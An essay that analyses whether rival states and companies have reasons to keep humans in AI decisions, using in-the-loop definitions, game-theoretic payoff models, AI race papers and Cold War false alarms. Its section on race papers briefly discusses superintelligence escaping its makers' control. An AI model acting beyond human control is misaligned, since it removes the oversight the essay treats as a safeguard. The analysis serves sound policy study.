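# Whether shared interests give states and companies reasons to keep humans in AI decisions

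## Human involvement in AI decisions and the interests at stake

Human involvement in AI decisions means that a person has a role in an action that software recommends or could carry out alone. The person may have to approve the action beforehand, or may only watch and be able to stop it. Armed forces must decide how much involvement to require when they buy drones and missile defences, as must a benefits office when it uses software to sort claims. Keeping a person involved takes time and wages, and it helps only if that person can catch the software's mistakes.

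Even rival governments say they want humans involved in military decisions. On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent added that the contest for AI supremacy would continue, and both countries' armed forces are automating. In January 2026 the Pentagon promised to become an "AI-first" force, and in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington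 think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Why would two rivals that are automating their forces want the same limit, and would wanting it be enough to make them keep it?

### Where the person stands

Officials and engineers usually describe the person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts.

With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. The Altius drone, made by the US arms company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but its operator must still make the final decision to attack, according to a 2023 account by the company's chief executive that appears in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In civilian use, the US Department of Homeland Security bars staff from arresting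 anyone or denying a government benefit based solely on an AI output. Since a 2026 revision, the department's chief AI officer can waive even that rule where the law allows, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) gives the example of Crotale, a French air-defence system that detects and tracks targets automatically and leaves its operator a limited time to override the software's choice of sensor. Adaptive cruise control puts a driver in much the same position because the car keeps its own speed and distance, and the driver can take over.

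When a human is out of the loop, no one can approve or stop the system's particular action in time. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds enemy radars and destroys them without further instruction. Spam filters that delete email before the recipient sees it work the same way, though the stakes are far lower.

Whether a person is "in the loop" or "on the loop" depends on what the loop includes. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) points out that a driver using cruise control is on the loop if the loop means keeping a distance from the car ahead, but in the loop if it also includes steering and the decision to switch the system on. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects more strongly that the term sets no minimum standard for the quality of human involvement, so an officer who clicks "approve" without looking counts as in the loop.

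The Altius also shows why a promise to keep an operator in the loop is hard to verify. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator *on* the loop, and it can run a whole mission with the operator only supervising. Whether the operator is in the loop depends partly on how the owner chooses to use the drone. An inspector who took it apart could learn what it can do, but not which procedure its owner would follow in a war.

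### Weapons, advice and real control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, which American experts adopted in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), also covers weapons that an operator can override, so an autonomous weapon may have a human on the loop or none. China's government calls only a much narrower class of weapons "unacceptable". Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from a research centre in Beijing, lists five features of such a weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes during the mission, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns in ways that people cannot predict. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a state gives up very little by promising to do without it.

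A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, and leaves the formal decision to a person. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) summarises a 2023 panel at which Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, explained how these systems differ from autonomous weapons. She said that an autonomous weapon connects data processing to the use of force, while a decision-support system needs a person to turn its output into action. The software might mark vehicles in satellite images, or also propose what to do about them. Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, thought people had a fair chance of catching errors when software marked images, but provided much less of a buffer when it selected actions.

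A decision-support system always has a person at the end of it, so it can satisfy any rule that requires only a human in the loop, even if that person doesn't decide anything. Meaningful human control requires a person with the time, information and authority to change the outcome. Involvement is nominal when a person formally approves a decision but lacks one or more of these. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross, another member of the panel, spoke of a "rubber stamp". In air defence, for example, Bode found that operators who are in or on the loop often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise force.

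States dispute what "meaningful human control" requires. American experts at Brookings say it requires informed and conscious decisions, enough information to be sure that the attack is lawful, tested weapons, and trained operators. Chinese experts at Tsinghua CISS note that the phrase is not an official military term in China, and take it to mean that humans confirm at critical points, such as when verifying the target and just before a strike. An officer who had only two seconds to confirm at each point might meet the Chinese definition but would probably not meet the American one. Klonowska doubted that control is a yes-or-no matter, since an officer with five hours to study an output can engage with it in ways that an officer with one hour cannot.

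Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can make human approval a formality even when the person has hours to review the output and full authority to reject it.

### What rivals can have in common

A common interest is an outcome that each party prefers for its own reasons. The United States and China can be rivals and still both prefer that no software error start a war between them. Breaking Defense (2025) puts human decisions on nuclear weapons first among their shared interests in military AI. The two countries' motives do not have to be the same. China's leaders see AI as a risk to regime and party security as well as international security, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

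The interest the two governments share here is avoiding an accidental war. Human involvement is a means to that end, and a government could want to avoid such a war while doubting that human involvement would help prevent it.

Unlike a shared interest, a shared moral value doesn't depend on results. Someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill will still believe it even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier and keeping the soldier loses a battle. A legal duty also binds regardless of convenience. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, keep harm to civilians in proportion and take precautions, whatever software they use. Governments tend to invoke values, duties and interests in the same speech, which makes their motives hard to read. But only an interest can become a reason to remove humans, as an interest in reliability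 would if software became more reliable than the officer who checks it.

### Reasons that depend on the rival

Whether a government has a reason to keep a person in a decision may depend on what its rival does. If keeping the person is better than automating whether or not the rival automates, the government has an unconditional reason to do so. If it is better only when the rival also keeps people involved, the reason is conditional. If automating is better in both cases, the government has neither kind of reason, even if it would prefer that nobody automated.

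The United States seems to have an unconditional reason to keep humans in decisions about nuclear weapons. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of its nuclear policy, declared that a human must be involved in all critical decisions on using them. China had made no such promise at the time. According to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024), the declaration made a joint promise less attractive to Beijing, because Washington seemed to be coaxing China into something the United States was already committed to. A declaration is easy to make, so it is weaker evidence than a decision not to build a weapon. Still, if American restraint had depended on China's, the United States would have had good reason to withhold the promise as a bargaining chip.

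Some reasons to keep humans in AI decisions hold only if rivals do the same. Suppose two armies each require an officer to approve every drone strike. If one drops the rule, its drones shoot first, and the other is at a disadvantage because it must still wait for an officer's approval. Each army can accept the rule as long as it believes the other keeps it. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟*, an explainer on the November understanding, describes states' fear that strict limits on their own systems would give rivals an advantage in response speed.

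A government may require a human decision for one weapon but not for another. In 2022, the United States and China both still required a human decision in nuclear command, but not in the shipboard defences that might face each other in a naval confrontation, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2022).

A reason to keep humans in AI decisions that depends on a rival doing the same is only as strong as each side's trust in the other, whereas an unconditional reason needs no treaty, inspectors or trust. Such trust is scarce in this field. CNAS found that neither side trusted the other over the risks of military AI, and War on the Rocks adds that cheating would be hard to detect and that states are reluctant to disclose what their systems can do. Confidence-building measures, voluntary steps such as a hotline or a notification that lower the risk of misreading a rival, may help in a crisis,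 but they would not show whether an officer had really considered a strike before approving it.

Companies can make the same comparison. A bank has an unconditional reason to keep a loan officer if the bad loans the officer prevents would cost more than the salary. Its reason is conditional if it would keep the officer only as long as competing banks also employ one.

### The interests on each side

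Avoiding accidental war is the most serious interest served by keeping people involved in AI decisions. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to judge whether the other government had attacked. The danger can also arise without an autonomous weapon. War on the Rocks reports that a false intelligence report written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran.

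Governments also want to keep command over their forces. In 2024 the White House forbade agencies to use AI intended to remove a human from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, a rule that DiNapoli cites. Reliability and liability concern both militaries and businesses. Under guidance in force since September 2026, the Pentagon treats AI-written code as unverified, requires human approval when AI changes safety-critical functions, and holds developers fully accountable for the result, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Companies must also consider their customers' trust. IBM, which sells AI systems, advertises keeping a human in the loop as a way to ensure that a person is accountable.

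The need for speed is probably the strongest reason to reduce human involvement in AI decisions. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop so that decisions could come "at the speed of relevance". Four years later, Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli quotes both.

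Human oversight also takes money and staff. Anduril sells its drones as teams under a single human operator, and much of the saving would be lost if that operator had to study every target. KJZZ reports that the group that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines on responsible AI had authority to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

Researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences argue that AI could speed up American nuclear decisions in a crisis and leave rivals less time to react, according to *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian article based on New York Times reporting. A government with that worry might seek a mutual limit, but fear of falling behind might also lead it to automate its own warning systems to regain that time.

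### Three questions

Whether shared interests keep people in AI decisions depends on whether the common interest exists, whether anyone acts on it, and whether the resulting involvement changes outcomes.

Leaders' statements can help show whether a shared interest exists, but two rivals can endorse the same statement while each hopes it will slow down only the other. The parties' potential losses are often a better guide to their interests than their public statements.

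Evidence that the shared interest influences states and companies has to come from their conduct, not just their written policies. Preferably, that conduct involves a sacrifice, such as holding back a weapon, refusing a contract or keeping a reviewer on the payroll. When the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, surveyed ten officials who were building AI projects for the Pentagon, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, KJZZ reports, although the department's guidelines encourage such monitoring. Even real restraint can be misleading evidence. Just Security notes that militaries often hold back autonomous weapons because the technology still has weaknesses, and such restraint may last only until engineers fix them.

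An army could put a person at every console and change nothing if those people have only two seconds to decide or simply trust the screen. The test of human involvement is whether it leads to better decisions than the machine would make alone. It may lead to worse ones, because a person can also overrule a correct warning or respond to it too late.

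## What strategic theory predicts

Enemies can have a common interest in how each of them builds and runs its forces. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin started from this idea in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). By arms control they meant any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits its violence or lowers the cost of preparing for it, with or without a treaty. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that the idea depends on war not being a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. For example, both sides would lose in a nuclear war started by a false alarm.

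A common interest doesn't guarantee that either side will act on it. In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that want only to be safe can still arm against each other. Much of what a state does to protect itself makes its rival less safe, so the rival responds, and both end up worse off. Jervis thought this security dilemma was at its worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Automation probably makes it harder to tell them apart. Software that lets a ship's missiles fire without waiting for an officer could protect the ship from a surprise attack, or from retaliation after the ship had launched one, and a rival couldn't tell from outside which purpose it served.

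### A model of two rivals

Suppose that two rival states each choose whether to keep a human in some military decision or to automate it. Four quantities determine what the choice is worth to a state:

- *g* is what it gains by being the only one to automate, for instance because its weapons fire first.
- *d* is what it loses by being the only one that does not automate.
- *k* is the expected cost of accidental war, meaning the chance that an automated system starts a war by mistake multiplied by the damage. Each side that automates imposes *k* on both states.
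- *c* is what it saves by automating, in wages for example, whatever the rival does.

If both states keep humans, each gets 0. A state that automates alone gets *g* + *c* − *k*. Its rival gets −*d* − *k*, because it suffers both the disadvantage and the risk of an accident. If both automate, their advantages cancel out and each gets *c* − 2*k*.

*k* is 10 throughout the table, and the other values vary. The numbers are only illustrative. In each pair, the first number is a state's payoff from keeping humans and the second is its payoff from automating.

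| Case | *g* | *d* | *c* | If the rival keeps humans | If the rival automates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 or 5 | −25 or −20 |
| Assurance game | 5 | 15 | 0 | 0 or −5 | −25 or −20 |
| Harmony | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 or −5 | −15 or −20 |
| Deadlock | 15 | 15 | 25 | 0 or 30 | −25 or 5 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by automating whatever its rival does. Automating yields 5 rather than 0 if the rival keeps humans, and −20 rather than −25 if the rival automates. Both states therefore automate and get −20, despite their large common interest in keeping humans, which would give each of them 0.

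The only difference in the assurance game is that automating alone brings a smaller gain, which no longer outweighs the added risk of accidental war. Each state therefore has reason to keep humans if it is sure that the other will, but to automate if it expects the other to automate. Either outcome can last, because once both have made the same choice, neither wants to switch alone.

In a harmony game, each state keeps humans in AI decisions because it has reason to do so whatever the others do. If it is the only one to keep them, it loses 5, which is less than the 10 in extra accident risk it would bring on itself by automating too.

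In Deadlock, by contrast, the private saving is so large that both states prefer joint automation, worth 5 to each, to joint restraint. They therefore have no common interest in restraint, and a treaty requiring humans in AI decisions would leave both worse off by their own judgment.

All four cases follow from three comparisons. A state gains by automating if *g* + *c* is greater than *k* when its rival keeps humans, or if *d* + *c* is greater than *k* when its rival automates. Both states prefer joint automation if *c* is greater than 2*k*, because each then bears a risk of *k* from its own system and another *k* from its rival's. A state choosing alone counts only the risk its own system creates for itself and ignores the equal risk to its rival, so two sensible governments can both automate even when each would prefer that both kept humans.

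In these terms, Jervis's advice for encouraging cooperation is to reduce what a state can gain by exploiting the other's restraint (*g*), reduce what it loses if the other exploits its restraint (*d*), make the outcome worse for both when neither cooperates, or give each side more reason to expect the other to cooperate.

### Nuclear launch, cyber operations and small drones

The facts the model depends on have to be established for each weapon. For nuclear launch, the saving *c* is trivial, since the officers who confirm a launch cost almost nothing compared with the weapons, and an accident would be catastrophic. The advantage of speed depends on whether nuclear forces can survive an attack. If the rival has submarines that would survive, launching a few minutes sooner doesn't prevent retaliation, so *g* is small. A state whose own missiles would survive can wait for a person to decide,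 so *d* is small too. The result is harmony, which fits the apparently unconditional American reason for keeping humans in nuclear decisions.

If a state doubts that its missiles would survive, the reason depends on what it expects the other side to do. The decision to use nuclear weapons follows the same logic, according to the forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). If both sides' retaliatory forces are perfectly secure, each prefers to hold fire whatever the other does. But if a first strike could destroy some of those forces, each prefers to hold fire only as long as it expects the other to do the same.

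AI could create such doubts. Qi Haotian, a security scholar at Peking University, writes in Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that better reconnaissance may let the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces, leaving the weaker side with a "use it or lose it" choice. That state would have to weigh the risk of a mistaken launch against the risk of losing its missiles before an officer could act. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise suspect that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They also report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear power, even if superintelligent AI made the attempt. So the nuclear case depends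 partly on whether AI can find submarines and mobile launchers.

Qi points out that AI enters nuclear decisions at many points besides the launch order, a complication the model leaves out. A state could require the president to order any launch but let software interpret the radar. It would count as having kept humans in the decision, yet it might still run much of the risk that *k* represents.

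Cyber operations are harder to place because they include very different activities. When software blocks intrusions into a state's own network, the risk of starting a war is low and the benefit is large, since no staff could inspect all the traffic. The result is deadlock, though a fairly harmless one. Breaking into a rival's military network is much more dangerous. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in the same collection, warns that governments which already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. But speed may also help an attacker a lot if it lets them exploit a flaw before the rival repairs it. If the gain from speed exceeds the risk, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if not, they are probably in an assurance game. Restraint would be fragile even in an assurance game, because the victim of an intrusion can't tell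 from the damage whether an officer approved it, so neither side has much basis for trusting the other.

Small drones look most like deadlock, at least once a war is under way. An accident can't start a war that has already begun, so *k* is low. The saving is high because one operator can run many drones, and because a drone that needs approval becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link. With *k* at 2 and *c* at 5, each side gets 1 from joint automation, slightly better than the 0 from joint restraint. Over a disputed strait in peacetime, the same drones could start a war. If that puts *k* back at 10, a saving of 5 is far too small to make joint automation attractive, and both sides again share an interest in restraint. A rule about where and when armies may use autonomous drones might therefore stand a better chance than a rule about the drones themselves.

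Deadlock means only that the two governments have no common interest in restraint. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, point out that targeting errors harm civilians, who are not players in this kind of game. Civilian losses affect a government's payoffs only if it chooses to count them.

### What the race papers add

Much of the recent theory is about whether to race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. Whether an officer must approve a strike is a different decision, but the same game-theoretic models apply to it.

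People want to race to build superintelligence because they believe the first state to do so would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that, if this is true, racing is also dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army would threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who commanded it could overthrow their own government. The paper concludes that each state would rather hold back if the other did, and calls the situation a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game.

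In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table swaps the last two values, which would contradict their definition.) With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. This is why they claim that monitoring could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

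I am less comfortable with a state's odds in the model above, because they depend on *p*, the probability that its rival keeps humans. In the assurance game, keeping humans has an expected payoff of −25(1 − *p*) and automating has one of −5*p* − 20(1 − *p*), so keeping humans is at least as good as automating only if *p* is at least 0.5. If *d* rises from 15 to 100, *p* must be at least about 0.95.

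A government that regards second place as subjugation would need to be almost certain of its rival. Rendall and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and officials who thought that way would have a *d* of that kind. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that races out of fear. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States thinks a Chinese success would be as bad as losing control, it goes ahead.

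*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between a normal and an accelerated pace of development. When the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks, both tend to accelerate, even if both would gain by slowing down together. When the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

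Despite its title, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is compatible with these results. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the harm of a disaster and *q* the chance that the winner loses control. Racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is below 10% and an assurance game when it is above 10%. The harm of losing the race affects how much trust a state needs, but it can't turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma because it isn't part of that comparison. So the dispute is mostly about how likely and how bad a disaster would be, which can't be determined by algebra.

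Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence than for military AI in general, because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres that a rival could see. They think arms control for military AI is unlikely to succeed, since it is hard to tell from civilian AI and will spread throughout the armed forces. A rule that an officer must approve each strike would also be hard for a rival to check, so their hope for superintelligence doesn't easily extend to human control of weapons.

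Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control of the AI. The fear of being overtaken is part of *d* and pushes a state to race, while the risks of war and loss of control are part of *k* and discourage it from racing. Because no state wants its rival to lose control, they argue, each has reason to share safety research, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

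Sharing would help both sides in the model, but safer machines would also weaken the self-interested case for human control before they made it unnecessary. If better engineering cuts *k* from 10 to 4 in the assurance game, the gain of 5 from automating alone exceeds the risk, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both states automate and get −8, which is better than the −20 they would have got by automating with the more dangerous systems, but worse than keeping humans.

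Qi is more pessimistic about motives. In Xiao and colleagues, Qi warns that China and the United States could "win the race but lose security", as each sees the other's new systems as pressure and responds with its own. Qi considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both powers hope to use AI to change the balance in their favour, not merely to preserve their positions. In the model, that means a large *g*. States that only fear being exploited will stop once they feel safe, but states that want the advantage will take it even from a rival they trust. Qi offers little evidence for this claim about the two governments' motives. If Qi is right, reassurance alone won't keep humans in the decisions where AI is expected to give a real military edge.

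### Insisting on the rival's human control

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the best arms control might involve each nation insisting that its adversaries keep human control of their military systems. They admit this sounds odd, but argue that a fully autonomous system pursuing military objectives without compassion could be more dangerous than an enemy officer.

The payoffs give another reason, which doesn't depend on anyone's compassion. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a state's own choice changes its payoff by 5, while its rival's choice changes it by 25. The rival's choice also matters more in the assurance game and in harmony, while a state's own choice matters more only in deadlock. In the other three games, each state therefore has more to gain from the other's human control than from its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would be better off giving up its own automation in exchange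 for the other's human control.

A state that planned to cheat would also demand that other states keep humans in AI decisions. An offer to accept the same limit is better evidence of good faith if breaking it would hurt the state that made the offer.

### The case for removing the human

The simplest objection to restraint is that a state that practises it alone gets the worst payoff. Küsters and Conradie favour strong human control, yet they accept that Western forces would be in this position if China and Russia did not also require human review. They call a promise that rivals can't verify "cheap talk". Such a promise puts the side that keeps it at a disadvantage and gives the other side no reason to change.

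They reply that democracies should keep human control anyway, partly because the law of armed conflict binds them whatever their enemies do, and partly because errors harm the state that makes them. A strike on the wrong building wastes munitions, hardens opponents and loses foreign support. If human review prevents enough of these errors, the saving from automating, *c*, becomes negative. Setting *c* at −6 is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into harmony, because a state facing an automated rival then gets −25 by keeping humans and −26 by automating. Whether one-sided restraint is a sacrifice therefore depends on whether reviewers catch enough mistakes to outweigh the delay. The strikes in Gaza and Iran that Küsters and Conradie discuss don't settle this. A human formally approved the targets there too, so the strikes are better evidence against nominal involvement than for the value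 of real review.

A less obvious objection is that removing the human might prevent a war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a party can gain power over an opponent by giving up its own freedom to choose. A threat of nuclear retaliation, for example, deters only if the enemy believes it, but once the enemy's missiles have landed, firing back saves nobody. An enemy might therefore attack in the hope that the surviving officers would refuse to fire. A machine that fires automatically removes that hope, but only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet "dead hand" system is the usual precedent.

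This argument has limits. Suppose an attacker would gain 20 from a strike that went unanswered and lose 80 from one that brought retaliation. It does better not to attack if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20%. If it sees a 10% chance that human officers would fire back, automation could deter an attack that the officers would not. If it sees a 30% chance, the officers already deter it, and automation adds only the danger of firing in response to a false alarm. Delegation is therefore most tempting for a state whose leaders or command posts might not survive a first strike, or whose resolve its enemies doubt.

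A state can also use automation to coerce a rival. Suppose *g* is 15, *d* is 5 and *c* is 0, with *k* still at 10. If one state visibly and irrevocably automates first, its rival gets −15 by keeping humans and −20 by automating too, so the rival keeps humans. Game theorists call this game chicken. Both states may rush to commit first and end up with −20 each.

Machines could also, in principle, make restraint credible. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might help states make binding commitments, which could serve cooperation as well as coercion. A missile that could not fire without a code held by a person would commit a state to human control, if its rival could be sure that the state had no missiles that could fire without such a code.

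### Repeated dealings and uncertain payoffs

So far each state has chosen only once. Real rivals face the choice repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state keeps humans in its decisions until the other automates, and then automates for good. A state that automates first gains 5 in that round and loses 20 in every later one. It therefore has no reason to automate first if it values the next round at least 20% as much as the present one, which is not a demanding condition.

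When cheating is hard to detect, states must be more patient for repetition to sustain restraint. If the rival needs five rounds to notice, a state must value each round at least about 72% as much as the one before. Küsters and Conradie warn that concern for reputation may stop restraining states in an acute conflict. A government that fears losing a war this month has little reason to care about its reputation next year. Two navies might keep officers in charge through years of peacetime patrols and drop the rule in the first week of fighting. In deadlock, repetition doesn't help, because neither side wants the other's restraint enough to give up its own automation.

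Governments also have to guess at each other's payoffs. Suppose two states are in fact in an assurance game, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other would automate regardless. Neither can then be more than 40% confident that the other will hold back, which is less than the 50% it needs to hold back itself. Both automate, and each takes the other's decision as proof that it was right. Rendall and colleagues fear something like this with superintelligence. They see little public evidence that China is racing to build it, but think Beijing may feel compelled to if the American claim that there is a race becomes widely accepted.

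Knowledge of one side's payoffs can also encourage restraint. Suppose one state has a reason to keep humans in AI decisions whatever a second state does, while the second has a reason to do so only if the first does. If the second state knows this about the first, it can keep humans too, and neither needs a treaty. This is an argument for a government with secure nuclear forces to make its restraint as visible as it can.

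Fear of accidents has to be mutual to restrain states. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to keep favouring acceleration until states build ways to coordinate around common knowledge of the risks. Each government must fear an accident, know that its rival fears one, and know that the rival knows this. A danger that both sides overestimated would still support restraint, while a real danger that only one side recognised might not. To estimate the true size of *k*, governments would need to know how often automated systems raise false alarms and how often the people monitoring them catch those alarms in time.

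## Historical cases of human control and restraint between rivals

American records from the Cold War partly show how often false alarms occurred and how people handled them. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 147 conferences in eighteen months at which officers had to judge whether something their sensors detected threatened North America. Four times in that period, officers moved to a second stage that brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had never reached the third stage, which would have included the president.

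### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The warning also appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow reached the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. They had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, NORAD got a separate test centre for $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile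 Warning System* (1981).

The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Staff called NORAD, where officers had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles.

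Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater write that the officers concluded this because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. A faulty chip had been writing 2s instead of zeros in routine messages. On 6 June, NORAD reproduced the fault while looking for it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

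Hart and Goldwater concluded that the electronics had failed and that people had prevented any irrevocable reaction. Those people could check NORAD's messages against independent information from the sensors. The controller who alerted the bombers had less freedom, because he was instructed to alert them on any indication of attack. Strategic Air Command later told its duty officers to compare the two sources first under most conditions.

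Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Jimmy Carter that "human safeguards" would stop any future false alarm from leading to an irreversible step. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He argued that nervous officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the same fault had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

The value of such safeguards also depends on what a country plans to do when it receives a warning. In the autumn of 1979, William Odom, a military officer on the White House national security staff, argued against launching missiles on electronic warning because the systems were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a false alarm that October, when a call left him wondering how to use the few minutes before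 a missile struck. A radar had mistaken a falling piece of rocket for a missile.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. According to Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile and rated the report as highly reliable. It soon reported several more launches, and the warning changed to "missile attack".

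Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the visual picture from the satellites did not confirm a launch. Petrov then told the next command post up that he judged the alarm to be false. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives several reasons for Petrov's judgment: a surprise attack seemed unlikely even at a tense time, a real one would have involved far more missiles, and the satellite system was new and known to raise false alarms. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

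Podvig thinks the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, apparently as far as the General Staff, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov. Even if they had believed it, they and the political leaders would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before deciding whether to fire.

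Soviet leaders could wait before firing because they expected enough of their missiles to survive an attack. According to one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Petrov gave his superiors good advice under pressure, but the more important safeguard was the decision, made years earlier, to build forces that did not have to fire on a warning.

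### Vincennes and Patriot

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft, but the crew had to identify them. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, acknowledged that the system's sensor data were accurate in his review of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

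The crew introduced the errors. A sailor detected a military identification signal, possibly from a different aircraft, and announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but no one else questioned the identification. About 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, another crew member began reporting that the plane was descending. It was actually climbing in a civilian air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Rogers, who was also fighting Iranian gunboats, had less than five minutes to decide.

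Crowe doubted that the wrong altitude was decisive. The plane had left an airfield that the Iranian air force also used, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. Crowe had an interest in that conclusion as the Navy's most senior defender. But a machine ordered to fire at any unidentified aircraft that behaved this way would have fired too, even with the correct altitude.

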